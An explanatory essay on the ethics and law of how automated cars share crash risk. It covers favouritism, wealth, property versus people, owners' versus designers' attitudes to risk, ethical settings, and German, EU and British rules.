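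The legal scholar Liu (2018) argues in *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles* that choices which seem defensible individually can become discriminatory when a program repeats them. A developer may copy one set of preferences into a whole fleet. Separate learning systems may also arrive at the same behaviour without communicating, because they have similar goals and operate on similar roads. In either case, the same kinds of people would repeatedly bear the extra risk, even though nobody intended to harm them.

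Liu takes several examples from the philosopher Patrick Lin. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and is programmed to minimise harm, it will hit the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. Lin has also pointed out that the same program would hit a sturdy SUV rather than a small hatchback. A single panicking driver might do this and deserve no blame, but as a rule in every automated car, it would penalise people for buying helmets and safe cars. A program that protected only its own passengers would be worse, because it would steer towards the lightest object in reach, often a child.

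Lin describes such programming as a kind of targeting. Liu thinks the word is too strong, because the program doesn't pick out a victim beforehand. It is forced to choose quickly, and it only makes some outcomes more likely than others. This is a fair point about intention, but people such as the helmeted motorcyclist can still object to a policy that puts them at greater risk, even if it doesn't identify them as individuals.

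The helmet example doesn't count against giving vulnerable people more room in ordinary driving. When there is enough room, a car can give a bareheaded rider an extra metre without taking anything from a rider with a helmet. Favouring one rider becomes unfair when the program shifts danger towards another because they took precautions.

In a thought experiment about favouring important people, Liu imagines a manufacturer giving a few outstanding individuals an "immunity device", a transmitter that makes automated cars steer away from whoever carries it. The first recipients might be Nobel laureates, and plenty of people might approve. But others would want one, and companies could sell the devices or give them to loyal customers. Once everybody had full immunity, the devices would be useless, so the makers would have to rank the devices. In an unavoidable crash, the car would then hit the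 person whose device ranked lowest.

A higher rank would be worth having only because others had a lower one. If everybody paid to move up a level, they would all be poorer but no safer. Liu also imagines a government using the ranks to reward good citizens and expose offenders to more danger.

A defender of the device might compare it to the guards and alarms that rich people can already buy. Liu answers that buying private security arguably doesn't send the danger directly to somebody else, whereas a car that swerves away from one person in such a crash has to go towards another. The contrast isn't perfect, because a burglar put off by one house may try the next, but that is the burglar's choice, whereas the car itself redirects the danger.

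The device for the boss's car is less of a concern if it can only make automated cars slow down, because nobody would then get hit in the boss's place. But slowing for some people's signals would delay everyone on the street, and people would still have an incentive to buy a signal. A town might allow such signals for ambulances but have good reason to refuse them to executives.

### Safety for those who can buy it

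Wealth can affect how much care people receive in traffic through who owns the automated car, as well as through who owns the car beside it. The philosopher Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, considers the period when automated and human-driven cars share the road. Automated cars will probably be a luxury at first. If they put their own occupants first whenever a crash is unavoidable, they will shift danger onto people who can't afford an automated car.

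In one of Berkey's cases, a bus carrying a driver and 30 passengers has swerved into the wrong lane of a cliff road, and an automated car with one occupant comes round a bend towards it. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, and the bus will have a 90% chance of going over the edge, which would kill everyone on board. The expected number of deaths is about 28. If the car steers into the cliff wall, its occupant has a 10% chance of dying and a considerable chance of serious injury, but the bus has a 99% chance of continuing safely.

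In another case, a small car is stopped across the road in front of an automated SUV. The SUV's occupant would be safest if the SUV crossed the oncoming lane to the far shoulder, where the worst likely outcome for the occupant is a minor injury. But this would probably make an approaching lorry swerve into the stopped car, and Berkey's probabilities give about 1.3 expected deaths. Steering into a concrete wall would reduce that to 0.02, but the SUV's occupant would face a 30% chance of serious injury. If the SUV crossed to the shoulder, it might not hit another vehicle, so statistics on crashes involving automated cars could leave out the deaths it had caused.

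Berkey proposes that firms program their cars to spread road risks as equally as possible among everyone motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a compelling moral reason to do otherwise. Reducing the total harm is one such reason, and it takes priority over equality. The principle therefore never requires a firm to make some people less safe merely to equalise risk, so it avoids the levelling-down objection.

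In practice the two aims seldom conflict. Nobody knows before setting out whether they will be in the bus or the car, so a program that minimises total harm gives nearly everyone about the same chance of being disfavoured. One exception is a person who always drives a cliff road in the direction the program disfavours.

Berkey is less certain about pedestrians. He suggests that, because pedestrians impose so little risk on others, it may be wrong for a car to swerve into one even if that is the only way to save several occupants from very serious harm. The total harm to the occupants could easily be greater than the harm to the pedestrian, so the fairness of making drivers bear their own risks would override the priority on reducing harm in this case. Berkey leaves a full defence of this exception for another occasion.

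A buyer might reply that automated cars make the road safer for everybody, so those who pay for them have earned a larger share of the benefit. Berkey would accept this if everyone could afford an automated car, because people who chose a more dangerous car for the pleasure of driving it could then reasonably bear more of the risk. But the argument doesn't justify giving a smaller share to someone who drives an old car because it is the only one they can afford.

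Manufacturers could also point out that they already sell large SUVs, which protect the people inside but are more dangerous to everyone else. Berkey responds that this should trouble us too. We usually praise a firm for making its product safer for the customer, and we overlook that with cars, unlike most products, protecting the customer can endanger others.

The most serious reply is that even selfish automated cars might lower everyone's risk, though not equally, and that people may refuse to buy any other kind. Berkey agrees that we should accept selfish cars if the only alternative were the present roads. But a buyer who understood how much safer an automated car was might accept one that treated others fairly. The surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. Waymo's long record on the road gives some reason for hope, but its passengers hire a ride instead of buying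 a car, so they may be less inclined to ask whom the car would save.

Berkey thinks each firm has a duty not to be the first to sell cars that prioritise their occupants. Once one firm has done so, it would probably be permissible for others to follow, because holding back would no longer change who bears the risk. This duty is a weak defence against an unscrupulous competitor, and Berkey would prefer a legal requirement.

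Automated cars that gave extra room to expensive cars would add to the inequality between rich and poor. Rich people would benefit from owning an automated car and also from the extra room that other people's automated cars gave them.

### Paintwork, animals and people

The right Hansson describes covers damage to property as well as to health, so the owner of an expensive car has a claim against careless drivers. But that claim is hard to compare with other people's. Suppose that moving over cuts the chance of a £2,000 scrape by two in 10,000, which saves 40 pence on average. If a serious injury counts as £1 million, 40 pence is also the average cost of a one in 2.5 million chance of seriously injuring a cyclist. A planner that simply added up money would therefore move over whenever doing so added a smaller risk than that to the cyclist.

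The cyclist gets nothing from this trade, and money can't restore a damaged spine as it usually can a bumper. Like the Munich planner's total-risk term, the sum also leaves out who bears the losses. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on risk, exposing one person to a 90% chance of death gives a lower total (0.9 expected deaths) than exposing each of 100 people to a 1% chance (one expected death), so it counts as the better option. Many people would think it fairer to spread the risk.

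Giving people absolute priority over objects would go too far the other way, since a car that could never add risk for the sake of property could not deliver goods, because every delivery trip puts people at some risk. Requiring a fixed minimum of room for every person, as in the earlier rulebook example, avoids this problem and lets the planner consider the price of nearby objects when choosing among the options that meet the minimum.

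Price can then deserve some weight. If an automated car has to reverse past a vintage car on an empty driveway, going more slowly prevents a real loss and takes only a few extra seconds. When there is a cheaper car on the other side, slowing down is still fair, but moving closer to the cheaper car is less clearly so, because its owner would face extra scrapes for the other owner's benefit. Moving over might still pass Hansson's test if everyone's premiums fell as a result and the person whose car was hit was fully compensated for the repair and for the trouble of being without a car for a week.

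When a collision could damage certain vehicles, a planner should count the danger or hardship to people, because resale value is a poor guide to either. If a car hits an ambulance on its way to a call, a patient could die, and a damaged fuel tanker could burn down a street. A van with a wheelchair lift may be worth less than a sports car but be much harder for its owner to do without.

An animal's market price shouldn't determine how carefully a car avoids it. An old mongrel might have no market value, while a new bumper costs hundreds of pounds, so a planner that used market prices would hit the dog to save the bumper. Nearly everyone would think that wrong, because the dog can suffer and the bumper can't. Avoiding a serious injury to an animal is worth a good deal of scraped paint, whoever owns the animal or the paintwork.

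Sparing an animal is not worth a serious risk to people. In both of Berkey's cases, the emergency begins when a human driver swerves to avoid an animal. Braking in the lane would have been safer for everyone else, provided nobody was close behind. A large animal such as a deer can also come through the windscreen and injure the passengers, which is a reason for an automated car to avoid hitting one, besides the harm to the animal.

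## Whose attitude to risk the car should follow

People can agree about how bad a scratched bumper, a broken leg and a death are, and still disagree about which chances to take. One driver will accept a slightly worse result on average to rule out the worst one, while another cares only about the average. An automated car could follow the attitude of its owner, or that of the people who program or regulate thousands of cars.

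### On whose behalf the car decides

The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. A car can't bear moral responsibility for what it does, so it must decide on behalf of a human. That person could be the user, who would otherwise have been driving, or someone who controls many cars at once, such as a designer, or a regulator acting for society. A user faces one dangerous situation at a time, whereas a designer decides in advance how every car will act in every situation of that kind.

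Thoma points out that engineers usually build in an attitude to risk without discussing it. They program or train the machine to get the best score on average, which makes it risk-neutral. Most planners work this way, although the Munich planner is a partial exception because of its worst-harm term.

Many people are not risk-neutral. Offered £100 for certain or an even chance of £300, plenty of them would take the £100, though the gamble is worth £150 on average. One reason may be that extra money matters less to people the more they have. Thoma, in a talk also called *Risk imposition by artificial agents*, illustrates this by scoring each amount by its square root:

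$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{300} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0} \approx 8.66 \;<\; \sqrt{100} = 10$$

A machine that maximises this score takes the £100 but is still risk-neutral about the score itself. The standard design rules out only what Thoma calls pure risk aversion, in which someone values every pound, or every life, equally and still prefers the safer option.

### One choice and many

Pure risk aversion seems reasonable in Thoma's first case. A rescue centre run by software must send its only team to one of two fatal accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has an even chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Going to the second would save 1.5 lives on average, so a risk-neutral centre would send the team there. But a human coordinator who chose the first, to be sure of saving somebody, would not seem irrational or immoral. For anyone who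 disagrees, Thoma lowers the chance of saving three people to 34%. Risk neutrality still favours the second accident, where the team would now save 1.02 lives on average, but it is hard to see anything wrong with choosing the first.

Suppose a designer has to settle 100 such choices at once, all in the same way. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people. With the original even chance, always choosing the second saves 150 on average. Thoma puts the chance of saving fewer than 100 below 0.5%, and the exact figure is about 0.04%. The caution that seemed sensible in a single rescue now saves about 50 fewer people on average.

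In Thoma's second case, a self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway is approaching a person who is stumbling at the roadside, while a car with two passengers comes up from behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing, so a risk-neutral car changes lanes. Thoma thinks many people would stay, even after time to reflect, to avoid any chance of killing two people. Over 100,000 independent repetitions, though, staying leads to about 300 deaths and changing to about 200. If the cars always stay, the chance of fewer than 250 deaths is about 0.1%, and if they always change lanes, the chance of more than 250 is about 0.7%.

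The same arithmetic applies to everyday delays. Suppose one manoeuvre saves 1.5 minutes for certain, and another has an even chance of saving 4 minutes or nothing. A driver making the trip once may well prefer the certain saving, although the gamble saves 2 minutes on average. Over 10,000 trips, the certain option saves 15,000 minutes and the gamble saves about 20,000. The standard deviation of the gamble's total is $4\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.25} = 200$ minutes, so 15,000 is 25 standard deviations below its average. A company that runs the cars can treat the extra saving of roughly 5,000 minutes as guaranteed.

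This assumes that every minute matters equally. If each passenger needs to save one minute to catch a train, 10,000 catch their trains under the certain option and about 5,000 under the gamble. Risk neutrality leads to good choices only if the company adds up what matters to passengers, which in this case is trains caught rather than minutes saved.

Repetition changes the calculation for individuals too. A commuter who faces the choice about delays 100 times has only about a 0.6% chance of saving less time by always gambling than by never gambling. Thoma accepts that people who face a risk very often have reason to be neutral about it even from their own point of view. The user and the designer should therefore mostly agree about short delays and minor scrapes. They disagree about rare and serious dangers, which a driver may never meet but a large fleet will.

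The smaller the gamble's advantage, the more times the choice must be repeated before always gambling is very likely to save more people. In the 34% version of the rescue case, a centre that made 100 choices would have about a 46% chance of saving fewer people by always gambling than by never gambling. Bringing that chance below 1% would take about 27,000 choices. The designer's case for risk neutrality is therefore weakest when the two options are close, although less is then at stake.

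### Objections and replies

Whose point of view the designer takes matters in Thoma's cases, because no car's choice in them affects the outcomes or probabilities that another car faces. A cautious user therefore gains nothing from coordination and has no reason to accept a riskier program. In other cases, cars often do better when they coordinate, for example by driving in a way that prevents jams. Thoma accepts that users and regulators would want the same program when coordination helps, because every user can see the benefit.

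Another suggestion is that the car acts for everyone involved, with users and designers sharing the decision. Thoma replies that they can't negotiate a compromise until they agree whether they are discussing one choice or 100,000. Sharing the blame is also awkward. If the cars copy their users' caution and more people die in total, it seems unfair to hold designers responsible for the total. It also seems unfair to blame a user for a gamble that a risk-neutral car took and the user would have refused.

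The economist Paul Samuelson studied people who turn down a single gamble but accept a long series of the same gamble, a combination that is hard to justify under standard decision theory. Thoma replies that nobody in her cases is inconsistent, because the user faces only the single choice and the designer faces only the series.

A reader of Thoma's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf?* (2021) raised a different difficulty. If a lone rescuer may reasonably choose either accident, asking what the rescuer should do doesn't tell the designer which to choose. Thoma's chapter contains two possible solutions. Designers could let users set their own level of risk aversion or, when they don't know a user's attitude to risk, adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable, a principle the philosopher Lara Buchak defends.

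People who think the car should follow its user's attitude to risk often say it would be paternalistic for a company to impose its own. Thoma thinks this assumes what it needs to prove, because imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was theirs to make. She finds it more promising to argue that companies and governments should stay neutral where reasonable people disagree, as they do about risk. Users are also closer to the harm, since they may be in the car and may have to live with the memory of a crash.

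One argument against copying users' caution is that designers decide for the whole fleet, so they would have to ignore deaths they could foresee. Two owners can also use identical cars in the same way and, by luck, only one of them meets an emergency, which is a reason to place responsibility with the company or with all users together. Thoma doesn't think the right answer is obvious and suggests it may vary from one use to another.

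*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) draws a similar contrast between AI agents that copy their users' attitudes to risk and those whose developers set those attitudes or tightly limit them. It uses the example of lawyers, who act for their clients but under their profession's standards. Similarly, a car's owner could choose its attitude to risk within limits that protect everybody else.

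### From attitudes to risk to favouritism

Favouritism is not an attitude to risk, so an owner who wants extra room for the boss's car cannot directly use the first half of Thoma's argument, and a regulator who disapproves cannot directly use the second. In Thoma's cases, the user and the designer both count every life equally and differ only in their attitudes to risk. Over many repetitions, the gamble almost certainly produces more of what the cautious user values. But an owner who counts a scrape on the boss's car five times as heavily as one on a stranger's car values something different.

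In the earlier example of a car passing between two others, moving away from the boss's car raised total contacts by about a third. For a designer who counts every contact equally, the result over many passes is almost certainly worse. But the owner counts each contact with the boss's car as five, so the owner's total falls from about 40 to 30 per 1,000 passes. Repetition also makes this improvement more certain, so it gives the owner no reason to reconsider.

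Thoma's lane-changing case also involves a choice about whom to protect. Staying in the lane endangers a pedestrian, and changing lanes endangers people in a car. Thoma stipulates that there is no other morally important difference between the two options. On a real road, someone who thought pedestrians deserved extra protection would change lanes for that reason, whatever their attitude to risk. A program that learned from this person's driving could wrongly infer that the person was risk neutral.

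Showing that favouritism is bad even by the owner's own standards requires looking at how owners' choices affect one another. Philosophers and lawyers have done this mostly while debating ethics settings, which let an owner choose how the car weighs its occupants' interests against those of other people.

### The case for letting owners choose

In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), Jason Millar, a philosopher who taught robot ethics at Carleton University, argues that owners should choose what their cars do in a dilemma. He imagines a self-driving car approaching a narrow tunnel on a mountain road when a child runs out and trips in front of the entrance. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar compares this to end-of-life care, where doctors let patients decide whether to have chemotherapy or resuscitation. He considers a manufacturer that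 makes the decision for every passenger as paternalistic as a doctor who treats patients without their consent.

Millar writes in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) that a passenger might feel obliged to risk his own life for a child. If Google had programmed the car to protect the passenger regardless, the car would be acting as Google's proxy rather than his. Millar says designers should seek consent in proportion to how serious the decision is, as in medicine, so cars should not ask about everything.

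The comparison with medicine works only for a passenger who chooses the wall and who, like a patient who refuses chemotherapy, risks nobody else's life. A passenger who chooses to hit the child is deciding about someone who has no say. Thoma notes that we don't usually call it paternalism to restrict a person's choices for the sake of others. Millar's argument therefore supports a setting that lets owners take on more risk much better than it supports one that lets them pass risk on to others.

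Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, propose a control with three modes. In altruistic mode, the car puts other people first. In impartial mode, it counts everybody equally and minimises deaths. In egoistic mode, it puts its passengers first. Because real crashes involve probabilities, they also describe a continuous version, in which the passenger's life gets a weight $x$ and a third party's life gets $1 - x$. The car multiplies each weight by the chance of death and chooses the action with the smaller result.

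Suppose swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 70% chance of killing a pedestrian. With equal weights, the car swerves. With a weight of $x = 0.6$ on the passenger's risk and 0.4 on the pedestrian's, swerving scores $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$ and going straight scores $0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.28$, so the car goes straight. If the pedestrian's chance of death were 90%, going straight would score 0.36 and the car would swerve.

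At an extreme setting, where passengers counted their own lives 99 times as heavily as a stranger's, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 2% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues want regulators or courts to decide how much selfishness to allow, and they think insurers should charge more for selfish settings. They also suggest that egoistic mode could cover the passenger's family and "significant others". If that included people in other vehicles, the knob would allow the same kind of favouritism that the driver showed in the boss's car case, but with lives at stake.

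Their reason for the knob is partly legal. The law may excuse drivers who harm someone else to save their own lives, but is less likely to excuse a programmer who made that choice for them in advance, while in no danger. If the passenger sets the knob, the excuse might apply again. Lin objects in *Here's a terrible idea* that this only moves responsibility from the manufacturer to the customer. It might even make the customer's position worse, because an injury the customer foresaw when choosing a setting begins to look premeditated.

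### Why selfish settings can leave everyone worse off

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that everybody would be better off if all cars had the same mandatory setting. *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022) summarises their example, in which three people travel in two cars and each is equally likely to be in either car. In a crash where somebody has to die, the expected number of deaths is 1 if all cars minimise deaths and 1.5 if all cars protect their own occupants.

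These numbers work out if two people share one car, the third rides alone, and each car is equally likely to be the one whose program decides who dies. If both cars minimise deaths, the person riding alone always dies. If both are selfish, the lone person dies half the time and the other two die the other half, which averages 1.5 deaths. On the same assumptions, one owner's chance of dying in such a crash depends on the settings as follows:

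| | Everyone else's cars minimise deaths | Everyone else's cars protect their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner's car minimises deaths** | 33% | 67% |
| **Owner's car protects its occupants** | 17% | 50% |

The 17%, for example, is for an owner whose car is the only selfish one. This owner dies only when they are riding alone (a third of the time) and the other car decides (half the time).

Each owner is safer with the selfish setting, whatever everyone else does. But if all owners choose it, each has a 50% chance of dying instead of 33%. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Gogoll and Müller, quoted in Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, conclude that governments should require every car to minimise the harm to all the people affected. Selfish owners have a reason of their own to accept a common rule, unlike the cautious users in Thoma's cases.

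The argument works best for people who don't know where they will be sitting. Somebody who always drives alone would die in all of these crashes under the mandatory setting, but in only half of them if all cars were selfish. A parent who always drives with a child would never die in them under the mandatory setting. The lone driver might reasonably vote against the rule, though such crashes are so rare that the rule would make very little difference to anyone's overall safety.

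A mandatory rule could also put people off automated cars altogether. Contissa and colleagues raise this as an objection, and the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues support it.

Bracanović rejects both selfish and mandatory settings. He argues that a selfish setting treats other people merely as a means of saving the passenger, when they have not agreed to be sacrificed. A mandatory setting, in his view, takes a grave moral decision away from individuals and sacrifices some of them for the benefit of others. He compares it to a hospital that kills one healthy patient and uses the organs to save five others, which would save lives at first but make people afraid to visit hospitals. He proposes instead that cars have no rule for choosing one human life over another.

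That may be possible in an emergency, for instance if the car always brakes in its lane. In ordinary driving, a planner has to divide the available room between the people on either side. Any division gives them weights, even if the weights are equal.

### What people choose when they program a car

Gogoll and Müller expect owners to choose selfishly, but experiments by the computer scientists Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch suggest that programming a car makes people less selfish. In a 2019 study, participants chose between their own comfort, such as running the air conditioning, and a shared benefit to the environment. Those who programmed an automated car in advance chose the shared benefit more often than those who decided as drivers. The researchers think this is because the immediate personal reward stands out less to people writing instructions for later.

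*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports a similar result from a game in which a group had to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Groups cooperated more and avoided the loss more often when participants delegated their moves to an artificial agent. The effect was weaker in groups that mixed people and agents, and traffic in the next few decades will be more like these mixed groups. Participants wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than people.

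Nobody's safety was at stake in either study. *What Might Sheep and Driverless Cars Have in Common?* (Blumenthal, 2021) describes four later experiments by De Melo, Marsella and Gratch that came closer to that. Participants had to program a car either to hit a wall, putting themselves at risk, or to hit five pedestrians. They were more willing to risk their own health when the risk to the pedestrians was greater, and were sometimes willing even when the pedestrians' risk was lower than their own.

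In the fourth experiment, the researchers told participants what their peers had chosen. In one scenario, the proportion willing to risk their own health rose from 30% to 50% when participants learned that their peers had taken that risk. Gratch warns that people also become more selfish when they learn that their peers don't care.

The table for Gogoll and Müller's example leaves out this influence. In the table, switching to the selfish setting lowers an owner's risk by 17 percentage points whatever other people choose. If people also follow their peers, a street where most owners had chosen the impartial setting might stay that way, and a few well-publicised selfish choices might spread. De Melo and colleagues suggest public campaigns that tell owners about the generous settings others have chosen. That would be cheaper than a mandate, but their participants were choosing in a simulation.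 People might be less generous with a car they had paid for and would ride in with their children.

### The settings that manufacturers sell

No manufacturer is known to sell an ethical knob, but owners can choose a driving style. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car a set distance behind the one in front, has long let drivers choose that distance from several settings. At the start of 2026, Tesla's supervised driving system had five speed profiles, called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. In the faster profiles, the car also changes lanes more often.

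These settings affect other people's risk, although they don't let owners choose how to weigh a passenger against a pedestrian, which vehicles to favour, or what chance of a crash to accept. At 30 metres per second, cutting the following time from two seconds to one reduces the gap from 60 metres to 30, and the people in the car ahead have not agreed to that. In 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because some of its earlier profiles let them roll slowly through stop signs. After the Mad Max profile appeared in October 2025, the American road-safety regulator asked the company for information about it.

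A driving-style setting mainly changes how the car weighs time against safety and comfort, which is different from risk aversion in Thoma's sense. In her lane-changing case, neither option saves time, so the car could not use an owner's preference for Chill to choose between them. Owners also learn little from a profile's name about how much danger it adds. They may know that Hurry is faster than Standard without knowing whether it doubles the chance of a collision or hardly changes it.

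An owner could still use these profiles to favour the boss by switching from Hurry to Chill whenever the boss's car came into view. The car would then drive more gently around everyone nearby, so it would not give the boss extra room by taking room from strangers. Other people might notice only that the car drove less considerately once the boss had gone.

### Recording the conflict

Astrid Rakow and four colleagues propose that developers deal with such conflicts while designing a car. In this approach, called conflict-sensitive design, developers look for situations in which values clash and record how the car should settle each clash. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) explains how this would extend the documents in which engineers already list the roads, weather and speeds in which an automated car can operate safely. Rakow and colleagues would add which values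 take priority in each setting, and when the car should hand a decision to its passenger or to a fleet manager.

Some priorities could stay fixed, such as safety over comfort, while others would depend on the trip. Arriving on time might matter more than saving energy when the passenger has an important meeting, and less on a day out. Sometimes neither value would have clear priority, and the car would have to make a trade-off or ask the passenger.

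The approach also covers conflicts that rest on a mistake. When two automated cars meet where the road narrows and each claims the right of way, their goals may really clash, or one car may only believe that the other has to give way before it can proceed. Rakow and colleagues use a formal model of each car's goals, beliefs and actions to tell these situations apart. They call for different remedies, since a signal could resolve a misunderstanding but not a real clash.

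The paper's main example is a dog that runs into the road. The car can hit the dog, swerve towards an oncoming car that might make room, or steer into the roadside barrier. The paper describes the two swerves as risking only material damage, which is optimistic, since a head-on collision could kill someone. If that assumption were written down, a reviewer could at least find and challenge it before the car went on sale.

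Once the dog is in the road, it is too late to ask the passenger what to do. Passengers can make only the decisions that can wait, such as whether to hurry, so the developers have to make the urgent ones. The method doesn't determine whether they should decide as the owner would or as someone responsible for the whole fleet would, but they could write down which they chose.

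## What laws and official guidelines allow

Developers who specify how a car should settle conflicts have to keep those decisions within the law. No German, European, British or United Nations rule for automated cars deals directly with the case of the boss's car. The rules on choosing between people mostly cover crashes that the car can no longer avoid, whereas the driver in the opening case was only deciding how fast to go through a gap. The Bavarian research institute bidt points out that such everyday decisions also distribute risk.

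### Germany

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) drew up 20 rules for Germany's transport minister. A former constitutional judge chaired the commission, and its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, car-company managers and a bishop.

Under Rule 7, if danger remains despite every precaution, the car must accept damage to property or animals when this prevents injury to a person. The commission knew that the rule could have bad results, for instance if the damaged property was a road tanker that spilled its oil. It adopted the rule anyway, because engineers could implement it and it would do the most good in most cases. If no person is in danger, the commission would put highly developed animals, such as dogs, before simple damage to property. The rule doesn't rank damage to one car above damage to another.

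In unavoidable accidents, Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. Rule 5, which covers everyday driving, calls for cars to drive defensively and pose "as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users". This supports giving cyclists extra room.

The commission also discussed programs that minimise the number of victims. It thought these could be justified if they reduced every road user's risk equally. It compared them to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest while nobody knows who will be harmed. A program that moved cars away from the boss and towards strangers would fail this condition, because the strangers could tell beforehand that it would work against them. Taken literally, the condition would also rule out a program that halved cyclists' risk and cut drivers' risk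 by a tenth, which would be odd given rule 5.

In 2021 the German parliament turned parts of rules 7 and 9 into law by adding section 1e to the Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). The section applies to cars that drive themselves in approved areas without a driver. Such a car needs an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

- It must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
- If harm to one of several different legal interests is unavoidable, it must take account of their importance, with human life as "the highest priority".
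- If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, it must give "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

The statute's ban on using personal characteristics is narrower than the commission's rule 9, because it mentions only danger to life, while rule 9 covers unavoidable accidents in general. Bidt's summary that laws and guidelines prohibit decisions based on personal characteristics therefore overstates the statute's ban. The ban would matter less if cars followed Hölzer's proposal to normally brake in a crash instead of swerving.

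It is unclear whether owning a particular car counts as a personal characteristic. In its explanation of the bill to the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, the government gave the same examples as the commission and introduced them with "for instance", so other characteristics could also count. But all the examples describe a person's body or mind, whereas ownership concerns property and being somebody's boss is a relationship. The government also said that any rule for such dilemmas must respect the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and the right to life. A court that started from those guarantees would be unlikely to let a car give the boss's life more weight, however it interpreted "characteristic".

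If both cars are parked and empty, no life is in danger, so the ban doesn't apply. The ranking of legal interests doesn't help either, because it compares different interests, such as health and property, and scraping either car damages property. Section 1e therefore has no specific rule for choosing between scraping the boss's car and scraping a stranger's.

The duty to avoid and reduce harm, by contrast, is not limited to emergencies. In the earlier example of a car passing between two others, moving away from the boss's car raised total contacts by about a third. A manufacturer would struggle to reconcile that with a system designed to reduce harm. Slowing down beside the boss's car would not create this problem.

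A driverless car must also obey the traffic rules that apply to human drivers, and these require more care around some road users than others. German drivers overtaking a cyclist must leave at least 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres elsewhere. They must also slow down and be ready to brake around children, older people and people who need help. Age therefore matters in everyday driving, although a car may not use it to decide who dies. As in the earlier rulebook example, a car can't reduce the minimum distance from cyclists to favour the boss's car.

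The Road Traffic Act also limits what people can tell the car to do. A remote supervisor may suggest a manoeuvre to a car that can't continue by itself, but the car must refuse and stop somewhere safe if the manoeuvre would endanger anyone. A passenger who wants to protect the boss's car should presumably have no more power than the supervisor.

### The European Union

Fourteen experts advised the European Commission in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020). Their recommendations aren't binding, but they cover everyday driving in more detail than the German rules. The designers of the Munich planner say they followed these recommendations.

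Recommendation 1 is that automated cars should not put any category of road user at more risk than conventional driving does. The experts apply this to every new model and software update, so a manufacturer can't excuse a dangerous update because its fleet is safe on average. They also say that less congestion or pollution can't make up for more injuries.

Recommendation 5 goes further and supports using automated cars to reduce existing inequalities. Researchers would compare each road user group's share of harm with its share of time on the road. Suppose cyclists account for 5% of the hours people spend in traffic but 15% of serious injuries, while car occupants account for 80% of the hours and 50% of the injuries. The cyclists' share of injuries is three times their share of hours, compared with about 0.6 times for car occupants. Regulators could then require cars to slow down near cyclists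 or give them more space, even if that left less space for less vulnerable road users.

The experts attach three conditions to this. The car must reliably recognise the people concerned, there must be evidence that they suffer a disproportionate share of harm, and the total harm to other road users must not rise above its current level. If the current level is that of human drivers, the last condition leaves room to shift some risk to other road users. Suppose human drivers injure 100 car occupants over some distance and an automated fleet injures 40. If giving cyclists more space raised the 40 to 50, car occupants would still be safer than they are now.

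This test would give little support for taking extra care around expensive cars, and none for taking extra care around the boss. New cars usually protect their occupants better than old ones, so if wealth made any difference to the ratio of harm to time on the road, the test would probably favour extra care around old, cheap cars.

But following the recommendations would not reliably reveal favouritism towards the boss, because the experts' categories are groups such as pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and vehicle passengers. If a car shifts risk between the boss's hatchback and a stranger's, the total for people in cars may hardly change.

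Recommendation 6 concerns crashes in which the car cannot avoid hitting someone. The experts suggest that the outcome can follow from the principles the car uses to distribute risk in everyday driving, without a separate rule for choosing victims. This makes an everyday preference for the boss more serious, because the same weights would apply in an emergency.

The binding rules are in the EU's type-approval law, which requires an authority to test a model before manufacturers may sell it. Regulation 2022/1426 sets the requirements for fully automated vehicles. Like the German statute, it forbids weighting people by personal characteristics when danger to human life is unavoidable. It also forbids putting the lives of people outside the car below those of its occupants, which would exclude the ethical knob's egoistic mode in these cars. Neither provision covers how much distance a car keeps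 from other cars on an ordinary street.

### Careful and competent driving in Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes its standard from human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that careful and competent driving is already the legal benchmark for people. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver. It is dangerous if it falls far below that standard and the danger would be obvious to such a driver. The danger can be of injury or of serious damage to property, so the law protects cars as well as people.

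The standard of care is a minimum, so a driver who takes proper care near a stranger's car breaks no rule by taking more care near their boss's car.

The 2024 Act requires the government to publish a Statement of Safety Principles, which ministers must consider when they decide whether a car may drive itself. The draft appears in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened on 17 June. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) by the law firm CMS. Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary papers, reports that the government expects the full framework to be ready by late 2027.

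The draft sets the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers. The department argues that this is higher than the average standard of driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported this standard and 39% opposed it. Some of those who wanted changes thought it too low, and others doubted that automated cars could meet it.

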